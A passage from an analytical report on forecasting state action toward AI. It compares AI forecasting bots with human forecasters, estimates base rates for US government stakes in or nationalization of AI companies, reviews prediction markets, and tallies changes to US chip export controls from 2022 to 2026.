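A negative score means that the professionals did better. The summer figure comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
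| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower than the professionals did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1 percent lower. Chance could easily explain the gaps in both 2026 tournaments. In the summer, individual professionals still took the top four places in a combined ranking.

AI systems did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. One came third in the spring. In July, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that a bot would win the summer cup at 15 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in September.

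ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half its questions come from data series and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, scored higher than the superforecasters on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute estimated how the same people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this is not a live contest. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

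The scores on market questions are also less impressive than they look, because participants could see a recent market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score from submitting that price unchanged. On an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50, copying the price scores 70.9. The benchmark's own basic models scored 68.1 with the price and only 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After correcting for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. There may be no market price for a new question about state action on AI.

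### AI forecasters on political questions

Fewer results cover politics alone. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who has worked with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he considers them close to the best human forecasters. The models' main advantage is the amount of research they can do. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Language models can still be overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

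FutureEval included many political questions, among them whether Anthropic would still be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, but its main scores combine all topics. Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, is making a direct comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from experts, Metaculus and three AI systems side by side. One system made its forecasts in mid-June and the Metaculus figures date from August 11, so any scoring will have to allow for the almost two more months of news that Metaculus forecasters had.

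Policy questions can also be conditional, a form that AI systems have had trouble with. An example is whether the government would require licenses for AI models if hackers used one to shut down a power grid. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told him that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

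Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that progress could itself cause governments to act. Alexander gives an example from the summer of 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. Even forecasters who understand politics well may expect too little state action if they expect slow AI progress.

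### How past events leak into a test of a language model

Researchers would like to test AI forecasters on past events because the outcomes are known, but a language model may have read about those outcomes in its training data. Telling the model to ignore that information does not reliably work, because people and models can't easily reconstruct what they would have predicted before learning the outcome.

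When a model is tested on past events, the outcome can leak into its forecast through web search, even if its training data ended before the event. A search limited to older articles can still return a page that its publisher updated afterward. The choice of question can also hint at the outcome if someone wrote the question after the event because the outcome was surprising.

A few leaked answers can change which forecaster appears more accurate. Suppose an AI system's true Brier score is 0.16 and the human forecasters' is 0.15. If the system finds the answer to one question in ten and scores zero on those, its average drops to 0.144, and it appears to beat the humans.

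The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions that had already resolved. Its developers checked for leaks and found few, so the result may well be right, but live results such as FutureEval's are stronger evidence. Tests on past events are especially doubtful for state action on AI because the cases are few, mostly recent and widely covered, so a new model has probably read about nearly all of them.

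### Combining models, crowds and AI forecasts

Combining forecasts helps most when they draw on different information. The AIA Forecaster did worse than market prices on a set of actively traded questions, but averaging the two beat the prices alone. Adding more forecasters of the same kind is less useful. In the summer FutureEval tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots.

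Statistical models deserve the most weight when there are many past cases, as with continuing wars. Crowds are more useful for a single decision that gets a lot of news coverage. AI forecasts are fast and cheap enough to repeat every month, which would be hard with a panel of experts. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for one that took five minutes. At that price, forecasting all three kinds of state action for 20 governments would cost about $480.

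Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that a government will blacklist an AI company next year. A base-rate model gives 3 percent, a crowd 12 percent and an AI system 9 percent. The simple average is 8 percent.

| Forecast | Squared gap if the government doesn't act | Squared gap if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate model, 3% | 0.0009 | 0.9409 |
| Crowd, 12% | 0.0144 | 0.7744 |
| AI system, 9% | 0.0081 | 0.8281 |
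| Mean of the three scores | 0.0078 | 0.8478 |
| Average forecast, 8% | 0.0064 | 0.8464 |

Whatever the outcome, the Brier score of the averaged forecast is 0.0014 better than the average of the three forecasters' scores. This follows from the formula for the Brier score, and the gain grows with the disagreement between the forecasts. One of the three forecasters will usually beat the averaged forecast, but nobody knows in advance which one.

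If the AI system mostly copied the crowd's forecast, the two forecasts should count as one. Their average is 10.5 percent, and averaging that with the model's 3 percent gives about 7 percent.

Extremizing needs more care with rare events. The Good Judgment Project's method moves forecasts away from 50 percent, so it makes low probabilities lower. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would turn 8 percent into 2.5 percent, which is below the base rate of 3 percent. Peker and Wilkening (2022) warn that extremizing can make forecasts worse when the forecasters share a biased starting point, and they propose moving away from that starting point instead of from 50 percent. If all three forecasters started from the base rate, their average of 8 percent means the news has raised the odds to 2.8 times their base-rate level. Raising that ratio to the same power gives 4.7 times, or a probability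 of 13 percent.

The same three forecasts can therefore give 2.5, 8 or 13 percent, depending on how they are combined. Too few questions on state action have resolved so far to estimate how much to extremize, so the simple average is the safer choice.

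## Forecasting government takeover of AI companies

No government has yet taken over a leading AI company, so forecasters have to take a base rate from other kinds of cases. Possible cases include inventions that the US government controlled, foreign companies that developing countries seized, and American companies that the US government ran, rescued or bought a stake in. The resulting rates range from about 1 percent to over 70 percent, mainly because the events are so different.

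### Government control of major inventions

Bill Anderson-Samways, a researcher who has written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compiled a list of important innovations, such as the laser and the first synthetic virus. The table shows how many the US government controlled, meaning it made at least half of the important decisions about their development and deployment. Shared projects count as fractions.

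| Innovations, 1886–2023 | Government-controlled | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 | 27.5 | 28% |
| During the world wars and the Cold War | 5.4 | 15.5 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 2.3 | 12 | 19% |
| Costly (over $1 billion, scaled to today's economy) | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| Less costly | 4.7 | 19.5 | 24% |

The higher rates of government control for costly and wartime innovations are based on very few cases. They may seem more relevant to AI because leading models are expensive and many officials see the United States as competing with China. But if wars made no difference, the government would have controlled about 4.3 of the wartime innovations, only one fewer than it did. With one fewer costly project under government control, the rate for costly projects would fall to 25 percent.

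The list also includes foreign inventions, such as the automobile, that the US government had little chance of controlling. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), prepared for a forecasting workshop, uses only American cases. It sorts 35 innovations into five reference classes, all of which arguably include AI, and calculates the share of each class that came from government-led projects. The share was 23 percent for past AI systems, 40 percent for general-purpose technologies, 57 percent for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 63 percent for ambitious science and engineering projects, and 78 percent for megaprojects.

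None of these rates measures takeovers. The Manhattan Project was a government project from early on, so the army did not have to take a nearly finished bomb from a private company. Today's AI companies, by contrast, already have investors, customers and working models. One workshop participant pointed out that the data contained no case of nationalization. With no cases in 35 innovations, the Jeffreys estimate is 1.4 percent per innovation and Laplace's rule gives 2.7 percent. Both are much better starting points for forecasting nationalization than 28 percent, which is how often the government led the work.

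### Seizures of foreign companies

There are far more cases of expropriation, in which a government forces owners to give up their property. Stephen Kobrin's *Expropriation as an Attempt to Control Foreign Firms in LDCs* (1984) counted seizures of foreign companies in developing countries from 1960 to 1979, treating all of a country's seizures in one industry in one year as a single act. It found 423 acts in the 1970s, with a peak of 83 in 1975. Later research found only 16 from 1980 to 1992.

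Assuming about 100 countries could have expropriated foreign companies, the rate fell from 42 acts per 100 country-years to about one. A forecaster who relied on the 1970s record would have expected more than 30 times as many seizures as occurred in the following years. Kobrin attributed the decline to governments getting better at taxing and regulating foreign companies, so that they no longer needed to own them.

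Christopher Hajzler's *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments* (2012) extended the record to 1993–2006. Seizures were still much rarer than in the 1970s, and oil and mining accounted for a disproportionate share. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), by Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin, found that between 1960 and 2006 governments were more likely to nationalize oil when prices were high and political institutions were weak.

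Like oil companies, AI companies could become profitable enough to tempt a government to seize them. Unlike an oil field, however, an AI company's researchers can leave. Most of the oil seizures also involved foreign owners and governments with few legal constraints. The closest parallel today would be a foreign government seizing an American company's data centers in its country, not the US government seizing OpenAI.

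### American precedents

The US government has taken control of private companies before, usually during a war or a financial crisis.

| Precedent | What the government took | Why | Main difference from an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Control, while the owners received compensation | Wartime congestion | Railroads changed slowly and needed less scarce expertise |
| Steel mills, 1952 | Control, until the Supreme Court ended it | A threatened strike during the Korean War | The government wanted existing production to continue, not to direct research |
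| AIG and General Motors, 2008–2009 | Majority stakes | The companies were close to collapse | Investors have been eager to fund leading AI companies |
| Intel, 2025 | About 10 percent, without a board seat | Support for domestic chipmaking | Intel was struggling and had been promised public grants |

During the Second World War, the government also seized dozens of factories and other businesses, often because of labor disputes, and later returned them. These seizures resemble a government takeover of an AI company in that officials considered private production essential to national security. But they rarely changed ownership, so they are better evidence about temporary control than about nationalization.

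The 1952 seizure of the steel mills shows the main legal obstacle. President Truman ordered it in April without authority from Congress, and in June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had exceeded his powers. A president who tried to seize an AI company without a law that clearly allowed it would have to expect a similar challenge.

Since 1945, the US government has acquired majority ownership of large private businesses in about three peacetime episodes: Conrail, which took over bankrupt railroads in 1976; the bank Continental Illinois in 1984; and the rescues of 2008–2009. All three were brought on by financial failure and falling value, whereas oil companies became more attractive to seize as their value rose. A model that pooled the two kinds of takeover might therefore find no relationship between a company's value and its risk of nationalization.

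The Intel deal is the best precedent for a minority stake because it is recent and the administration that made it is still in office. By June 2026, the government also held stakes in IBM and several quantum computing and mineral companies, according to a machine-written summary by Octagon AI, a site that analyzes prediction markets.

### The IAPS workshop

Anderson-Samways and Delaney invited 26 people to their three-hour online workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The participants first gave their own probabilities and reasons, then read one another's, looked at the reference classes, discussed their disagreements and made final forecasts. The main result is the average of these final forecasts.

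Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build and acquire AIR-10, the first AI system to make the work of leading AI research teams ten times faster. They had to assume that AIR-10 would first be developed in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop development, obtained the final model, and decided how to use it.

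The average was 34 percent, with 28 percent among forecasters and 40 percent among experts. Participants split this total among five scenarios:

| How the government leads the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| It coordinates two or more laboratories | 14% |
| It hires one private company, which agrees voluntarily | 9% |
| One government laboratory does all the work | 4% |
| A project starts at one private company and moves to a government laboratory | 4% |
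| It legally compels one private company to do the work | 3% |

The fourth scenario, "nationalization", is much narrower than the usual meaning of the word. If the government nationalized a company before the final project began, the result could count as a government laboratory. If it merged several companies, the result would be a consortium. If it took over a company after the model was finished, the project would not count as government-led. The workshop's 4 percent is therefore not an estimate of the overall chance that the government nationalizes an AI company.

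Every figure is also conditional on AIR-10 arriving in the United States by 2035. If the chance of that were 80 percent, the unconditional probability would be 27 percent for a government-led AIR-10 by then and about 3 percent for the nationalization scenario. Neither figure includes takeovers in futures where AIR-10 arrives later or in another country.

The participants were very uncertain. The average 90 percent interval for the main question ran from 11 to 61 percent. Each participant was supposed to choose a range that would probably contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. Because only 11 people took part, the gap between experts and forecasters is weak evidence about the two groups in general.

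The reference classes seem to have influenced the result only slightly. Weighting all five equally produced an estimate of 59 percent, and eight participants cited the data as a reason to raise their forecasts, but their initial forecasts still closely predicted their final ones. Four participants thought Washington would prefer to support private development, and four doubted it could set up a project before AIR-10 arrived. Faster AI progress than participants expected would leave less time for a government-led project, but it could also frighten officials into acting.

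Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a Metaculus forecast of a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI". By contrast, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that some kind of government project to build artificial general intelligence would exist by 2027 or 2028.

### The 2026 proposals for government stakes

On June 5, 2026, President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar argument for public ownership a few days earlier. Many of Trump's supporters distrusted AI companies, so the idea had some appeal in both parties.

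Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares. Sanders wanted to go further, while Anthropic did not take part. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was still promoting government stakes later that month.

On July 2, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that a public stake was the best way to share the gains from AI. He also suggested that other leading AI companies give 5 percent each (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). At the time, AI companies were under scrutiny in Washington over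 the misuse of their models and over who would benefit from their high valuations (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026).

A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not held similar talks. By early December, there was no public sign of a completed deal with either company.

A 5 percent stake is only the second rung of the takeover ladder and would not give the government control unless it came with special rights. The proposal was formally voluntary, though a company under political pressure may offer shares to avoid something worse.

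In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would give the state great power over AI companies without requiring it to own shares in them.

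### What the prediction markets show

Trump's remarks caused a large but short-lived jump in the markets. On Kalshi, a real-money exchange, the chance of a government stake in OpenAI before 2027 rose from 18 to 64 percent in three days, according to Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence*. Accrue's *which companies will the us take a stake in* shows a similar Polymarket contract at only 16 percent in mid-July, after the reports about the 5 percent offer.

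| Question | Price | Date | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?" (OpenAI) | 64% | Early June 2026 | Real money |
| "Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?" | 16% | July 14, 2026 | About $1,000 |
| The same question for Anthropic | 20% | July 14, 2026 | About $1,000 |
| US government takes control of any AI company or project before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 | Real money |
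| "By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized in the US?" (2028) | 31% | January 2025 | Play money |
| "Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?" | 42% | January 2025 | Play money |

The Polymarket prices reflect about $1,000 of total trading, so they are hardly more informative than one person's opinion. Anthropic's price had just dropped 24.5 points but was still higher than OpenAI's, even though OpenAI was the company that had offered shares.

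According to Solflare's *Which companies will the US take a stake in before 2027?*, Kalshi's rules count direct shares, voting shares and some rights that convert into shares, but not ordinary loans or bonds. A stake of any size would therefore count, even one that gave the government no influence. With less than four weeks left in 2026, the market now looks very unlikely to resolve "yes" for OpenAI.

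Octagon AI reported the 40 percent market price, and its own model also gave exactly 40.0 percent. The match suggests that the model relied on the market price, so its estimate adds little independent evidence. The market had stayed between 34 and 43 percent. If the risk were constant from June 2026 to the end of 2029, a price of 40 percent would imply about a 25 percent chance over any two years. That is far above the historical rate of nationalization, but the government could take "control" of a project without buying the company.

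Manifold's play-money questions are older and have looser criteria. *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* counts anything that leading news networks or the government call a nationalization. It also counts a new government project that becomes the country's leading AI laboratory, even if no private company changes owners. Every option from 2031 onward, including "Later or never", stood at 50 percent, which suggests hardly anyone had traded them. A related question put the chance that the US or Britain would nationalize a leading laboratory by 2035 at 44 percent, only two points above the figure for a top American laboratory by 2030.

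*Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, another Manifold question, separates "soft" from "hard" nationalization by 2030. In 2025, traders gave xAI a 56 percent chance of soft nationalization and a 30 percent chance of hard nationalization. Changing only the definition nearly halved the probability.

The workshop's 4 percent and the markets' 40 percent can both be reasonable forecasts because they cover different events. The workshop figure is the chance of a particular kind of transfer in the middle of one project, while the market figure covers any AI company and many possible forms of control. Neither estimates the chance of a 5 percent stake, for which the market price ranged from 16 to 64 percent within six weeks.

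### The "soft nationalization" thesis

Some analysts expect the government to gain control gradually, without buying AI companies. It could begin with reporting rules and inspections, then require approval for customers, large training runs or new models, and eventually place officials on company boards. Proponents of this "soft nationalization" argue that it would meet most national security needs, while full nationalization would be expensive, slow innovation and provoke lawsuits. The government also could not easily buy only the AI part of Google or Meta, because both are enormous companies whose AI work is closely tied to the rest of their business.

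The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in June 2026, describes a similar path in three stages. The government first learns what companies are building, then restricts what they may release, and finally brings their work into secret defense and intelligence programs. Full nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The article names four developments that could push Washington further: a model whose dangerous abilities are widely recognized, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough or similar geopolitical shock.

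Kobrin found that seizures became rare once governments had other ways to control companies, which supports this thesis. A dispute in early 2026 also fits, because it was about control but didn't require a change of ownership. The Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over limits on military use and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production.

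The Cairo Review writes that "soft nationalization is already underway", but this is hard to test because almost any new rule or contract could count as evidence for it. Analysts could make the claim testable by predicting, for example, that the government will require approval for new models by a certain date but will not own a majority of any AI company.

### Calls for nationalization and the case against it

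Supporters of full nationalization have different reasons for wanting it, which imply different triggers. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed in August 2026 that the government turn the two companies into national laboratories if they fail financially. This would resemble the 2008 rescues, except that the government would keep the companies for public research instead of selling its shares later.

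By contrast, Ackerman argued in October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and too dangerous to leave to wealthy owners. On that view, success in building more capable AI makes nationalization more urgent because it would give the owners more power. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review.

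Opponents also object to much weaker measures. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting government stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. Workshop participants warned that many employees might resign in protest, which could leave the government owning a company but unable to develop its next model.

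Published arguments are weak predictors because writers can call for nationalization for years without any official acting on it. Trump's remarks matter more, since he can start negotiations. But after six months, his remarks have not led to any known transfer of shares.

### The Chinese route

China's government has much more power over private companies, but that may not make formal nationalization more likely. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing can already steer AI companies through registration rules, security reviews, state contracts and access to computing power. Taking over a company could drive away its best researchers and slow its work. China's leaders also want AI to spread through the whole economy, which gives them a reason to keep private companies competing.

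According to the article, Beijing would likely consider harsher measures if an essential company resisted its guidance, a serious safety or political incident occurred, or a war over Taiwan seemed close. An American breakthrough could have the same effect, as could losing control of the computing power Chinese companies use abroad. Even then, the first step would probably be stricter licensing or direct instructions rather than expropriation.

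In China, a small state stake can also come with decision rights. In 2021, a state-backed investor acquired 1 percent of a major ByteDance subsidiary along with the right to appoint a director. The US government's 10 percent stake in Intel is larger but came without a board seat, so comparing the two by size alone would be misleading. Forecasting questions about China should therefore focus on decision rights, and forecasters should not apply American base rates for ownership there.

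### A worked estimate to the end of 2028

The forecast covers five companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and the owner of xAI. The first question is whether the US government will acquire a stake of any size in at least one of them by December 31, 2028, and the second is whether it will own more than half of one by that date. Shares held in a public wealth fund count, but those that the federal employees' retirement plan holds through index funds do not. Trump's current term lasts until January 2029, so the forecast has to allow for a new president only if he leaves office early.

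**A stake of any size.** The inputs below are judgments, and other forecasters can replace them with their own.

1. Suppose the government acquires stakes in 12 companies a year, out of 150 that are strategically important enough to be candidates. That gives a base rate of 8 percent per company per year.
2. Leading AI companies can usually raise money privately, so they need the government less than Intel did. Halving the rate gives 4 percent.
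3. Over two years, five companies provide ten company-years. If their risks were independent, the chance of at least one stake would be 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34 percent. If all five companies or none gave up shares, it would be 1 − 0.96², or 8 percent. Altman's proposal covered several companies, but OpenAI could also make a deal alone. The midpoint is 21 percent.
4. As a check, estimate each route to a stake separately:

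| Route | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated transfer | 40% serious talks × 40% agreement × 60% completed in time | 9.6% |
| Shares in return for public money or other support | Direct judgment | 4% |
| Financial rescue | 10% need for a rescue × 30% rescue with shares | 3% |
| Nationalization for security reasons | From the second estimate below | 2% |

5. The chance that at least one route leads to a stake is 1 − (0.904 × 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 17.5 percent. Averaging this with the 21 percent from step 3 gives about 19 percent.

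Step 3 would give 36 percent with 75 candidate companies instead of 150, and 11 percent with 300, so a reasonable range for the final estimate is about 10 to 35 percent.

**Majority ownership.** This estimate combines the risk of a financial rescue with the risk of nationalization for security reasons.

1. Three episodes in roughly 80 years give a rate of 3.75 percent a year, or 7.4 percent over two years, for majority ownership in any industry. If there is a one in ten chance that such an episode would include one of the five AI companies, the rescue risk is 0.7 percent.
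2. For security reasons, start with the workshop's 4 percent for a project that moves from a private company to a government laboratory. Add half of the 4 percent for a government laboratory, to allow for companies nationalized before the project starts. Spreading the total of 6 percent evenly over 2025–2035 gives 1.1 percent for two years.
3. Double this to 2.2 percent, because AI has advanced quickly and the risk probably rises as it becomes more powerful.
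4. Combining the two risks gives 1 − (0.993 × 0.978), or about 3 percent.

Step 2 treats the workshop's condition as certain to be met, which makes the estimate slightly too high. It also leaves out consortia, some of which might involve a change of ownership. The doubling in step 3 is the weakest part of the calculation, but even without it the answer would be about 2 percent.

The probability of a government takeover in the broader sense is higher than 3 percent, because the state could gain the final say over a company's AI development through a contract or a legal order. This may explain part of the gap between the 3 percent estimate and the market's 40 percent for "control" before 2030.

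New evidence should change the two estimates by different amounts. If OpenAI and the White House signed an agreement on a 5 percent stake, that would complete the first two steps of the negotiated route and raise the chance of a government stake to at least 60 percent. The chance of majority ownership should barely change unless the agreement gave the government an option to buy more shares or OpenAI was running out of money.

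## Forecasting controls on computing power

US rules on exporting AI chips have changed often enough for forecasters to estimate a base rate. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tightened or loosened them about three times a year. Limits on the computing power that companies may use inside the United States have almost no precedents, so forecasting them still depends mostly on judgment.

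### Fourteen changes in four years

The list below covers rules and licensing decisions that made AI chips, or computing power from them, significantly easier or harder for foreign customers to buy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) has a timeline that runs to September 2025. Later entries come from BIS's published rules and the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

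| Date | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2022 | First controls on selling advanced AI chips to China | Tighter |
| Jan. 2023 | Controls extended to Macau | Tighter |
| Oct. 2023 | Licenses required for chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits | Tighter |
| Oct. 2024 | Approved foreign data centers allowed to receive chips without individual licenses | Looser |
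| Dec. 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| Jan. 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips | Tighter |
| Apr. 2025 | License required for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule withdrawn | Looser |
| Aug. 2025 | H20 and a similar AMD chip approved for sale in China | Looser |
| Sept. 2025 | Affiliates Rule, which extends controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones | Tighter |
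| Nov. 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| Jan. 2026 | Case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip | Looser |
| July 2026 | License-free chips for the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies | Looser |
| Nov. 2026 | Limits on remote access by Chinese companies, and licenses for five more countries | Tighter |

The list leaves out controls that cover only chipmaking machines or design software, and routine additions to the Entity List, BIS's blacklist of foreign companies. It also omits the export directive that made Anthropic suspend a model, because that directive did not restrict chips.

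Some decisions are hard to classify. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. But BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the overall effect was to tighten controls. In May 2026, BIS told exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign branches. The requirement sounded new but dated from November 2023, so the guidance isn't on the list.

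The regulations can also be stricter than their enforcement. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the regulations still required a license for advanced chips worldwide in July 2026, but BIS enforced this only for certain countries and companies. Software that read only the regulations would have missed the limited enforcement and recorded a worldwide control.

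### Whether the rules will change, and in which direction

A record that begins with an event overstates the rate, because the event is the reason for starting there. Without the first rule, there were 13 changes in about 4.15 years, or 3.1 a year. Seven were tightenings (1.7 a year) and six were loosenings (1.4 a year). If changes occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in a year is:

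chance = 1 − e^(−rate)

This gives a 96 percent chance of any change, an 82 percent chance of a tightening and a 76 percent chance of a loosening. The record is consistent with these figures. No full year has passed without a change since October 2022, and about 92 percent of all one-year periods included a tightening.

It is therefore easy to forecast that the rules will change, but much harder to forecast the direction. Always guessing that the next change would be a tightening would have been right 7 times out of 13, which is not noticeably better than flipping a coin. Guessing that each change would go the same way as the one before would have been right just as often.

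Tighter controls don't always last. The government largely undid all three of its 2025 tightenings within about four months. It withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, though a companion rule requiring chipmakers to check their customers stayed in force. The answer to whether BIS will issue a stricter rule can therefore differ from the answer to whether the rules will be stricter at the end of the year.

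The controls change often partly because BIS can act alone and quickly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The November 2026 rule took effect four days after BIS announced it, so forecasters can't count on a long public process for advance warning.

### A new president and a trade truce

A forecaster could have named a change of president in advance as a possible cause of drift. The table splits the record at January 20, 2025, and again leaves out the first rule.

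| Administration | Years | Tightenings | Loosenings | Tightenings per year | Loosenings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | 2.3 | 4 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Trump | 1.9 | 3 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The rate of tightening hardly changed, but loosening became about six times as frequent. If the rate of loosening had stayed constant, the chance that at least five of the six loosenings would fall under Trump would be about 7 percent. This is some evidence of a real change, but it is not conclusive. The result for tightening depends on which actions are counted. The Congressional Research Service's timeline also includes two batches of Chinese companies that BIS blacklisted in March and September 2025, and counting them would raise Trump's rate to 2.7 tightenings a year.

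Deals accompanied four of the five decisions to loosen controls under Trump. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their proceeds from the chips approved in August 2025. For the H200, Trump announced a 25 percent fee in December 2025, five weeks before the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule for the Emirates followed an AI agreement from May 2025, and Miller & Chevalier attribute the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to trade talks with China. The fifth decision, to withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, came amid protests from industry and allies. News of a deal may therefore help predict loosening, but this pattern comes from five past cases and needs testing on new ones.

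The effect of the trade talks is harder to measure. Under Trump, controls were tightened twice in the ten months before BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule and once in the 13 months after. With only three events, chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about 40 percent of the time. Some of the best evidence is a report, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that BIS held back controls on China during tariff talks in 2025.

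The two governments' timing also suggests a link. In early November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the Affiliates Rule again, to January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected this to the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China extended a suspension of its own controls on 16 American entities for the same two months.

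Yet the remote-access rule took effect only ten days later, so the truce did not prevent every tightening of controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive. A model based only on the trade talks would have missed that trigger.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published plans that were only partly helpful for forecasting. They called for formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule by the end of September 2026, but this happened in November. The new rule that rescinded it also contained major restrictions, not all of which were expected, according to the law firm review *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026)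 says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule. If other parts of the government keep writing chip rules, BIS's past behavior will become a weaker guide to future controls.

### Limits inside the United States

Three proposed controls would go beyond export rules. A cap on training compute would forbid training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A license to train would allow larger training runs only with the government's permission. Mandatory location checks would show roughly where chips are, so that officials could detect smuggling.

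Numerical limits have precedents in export rules. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how much computing power each company could send to most countries. The H200 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. The November 2026 rule requires a license when a data center supplies Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 570 chips at the H200 rule's upper performance limit.

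These cases show that officials can write and administer such limits. They are weak evidence of whether the government would impose one on American companies, which have more political influence than foreign customers and could challenge it in court.

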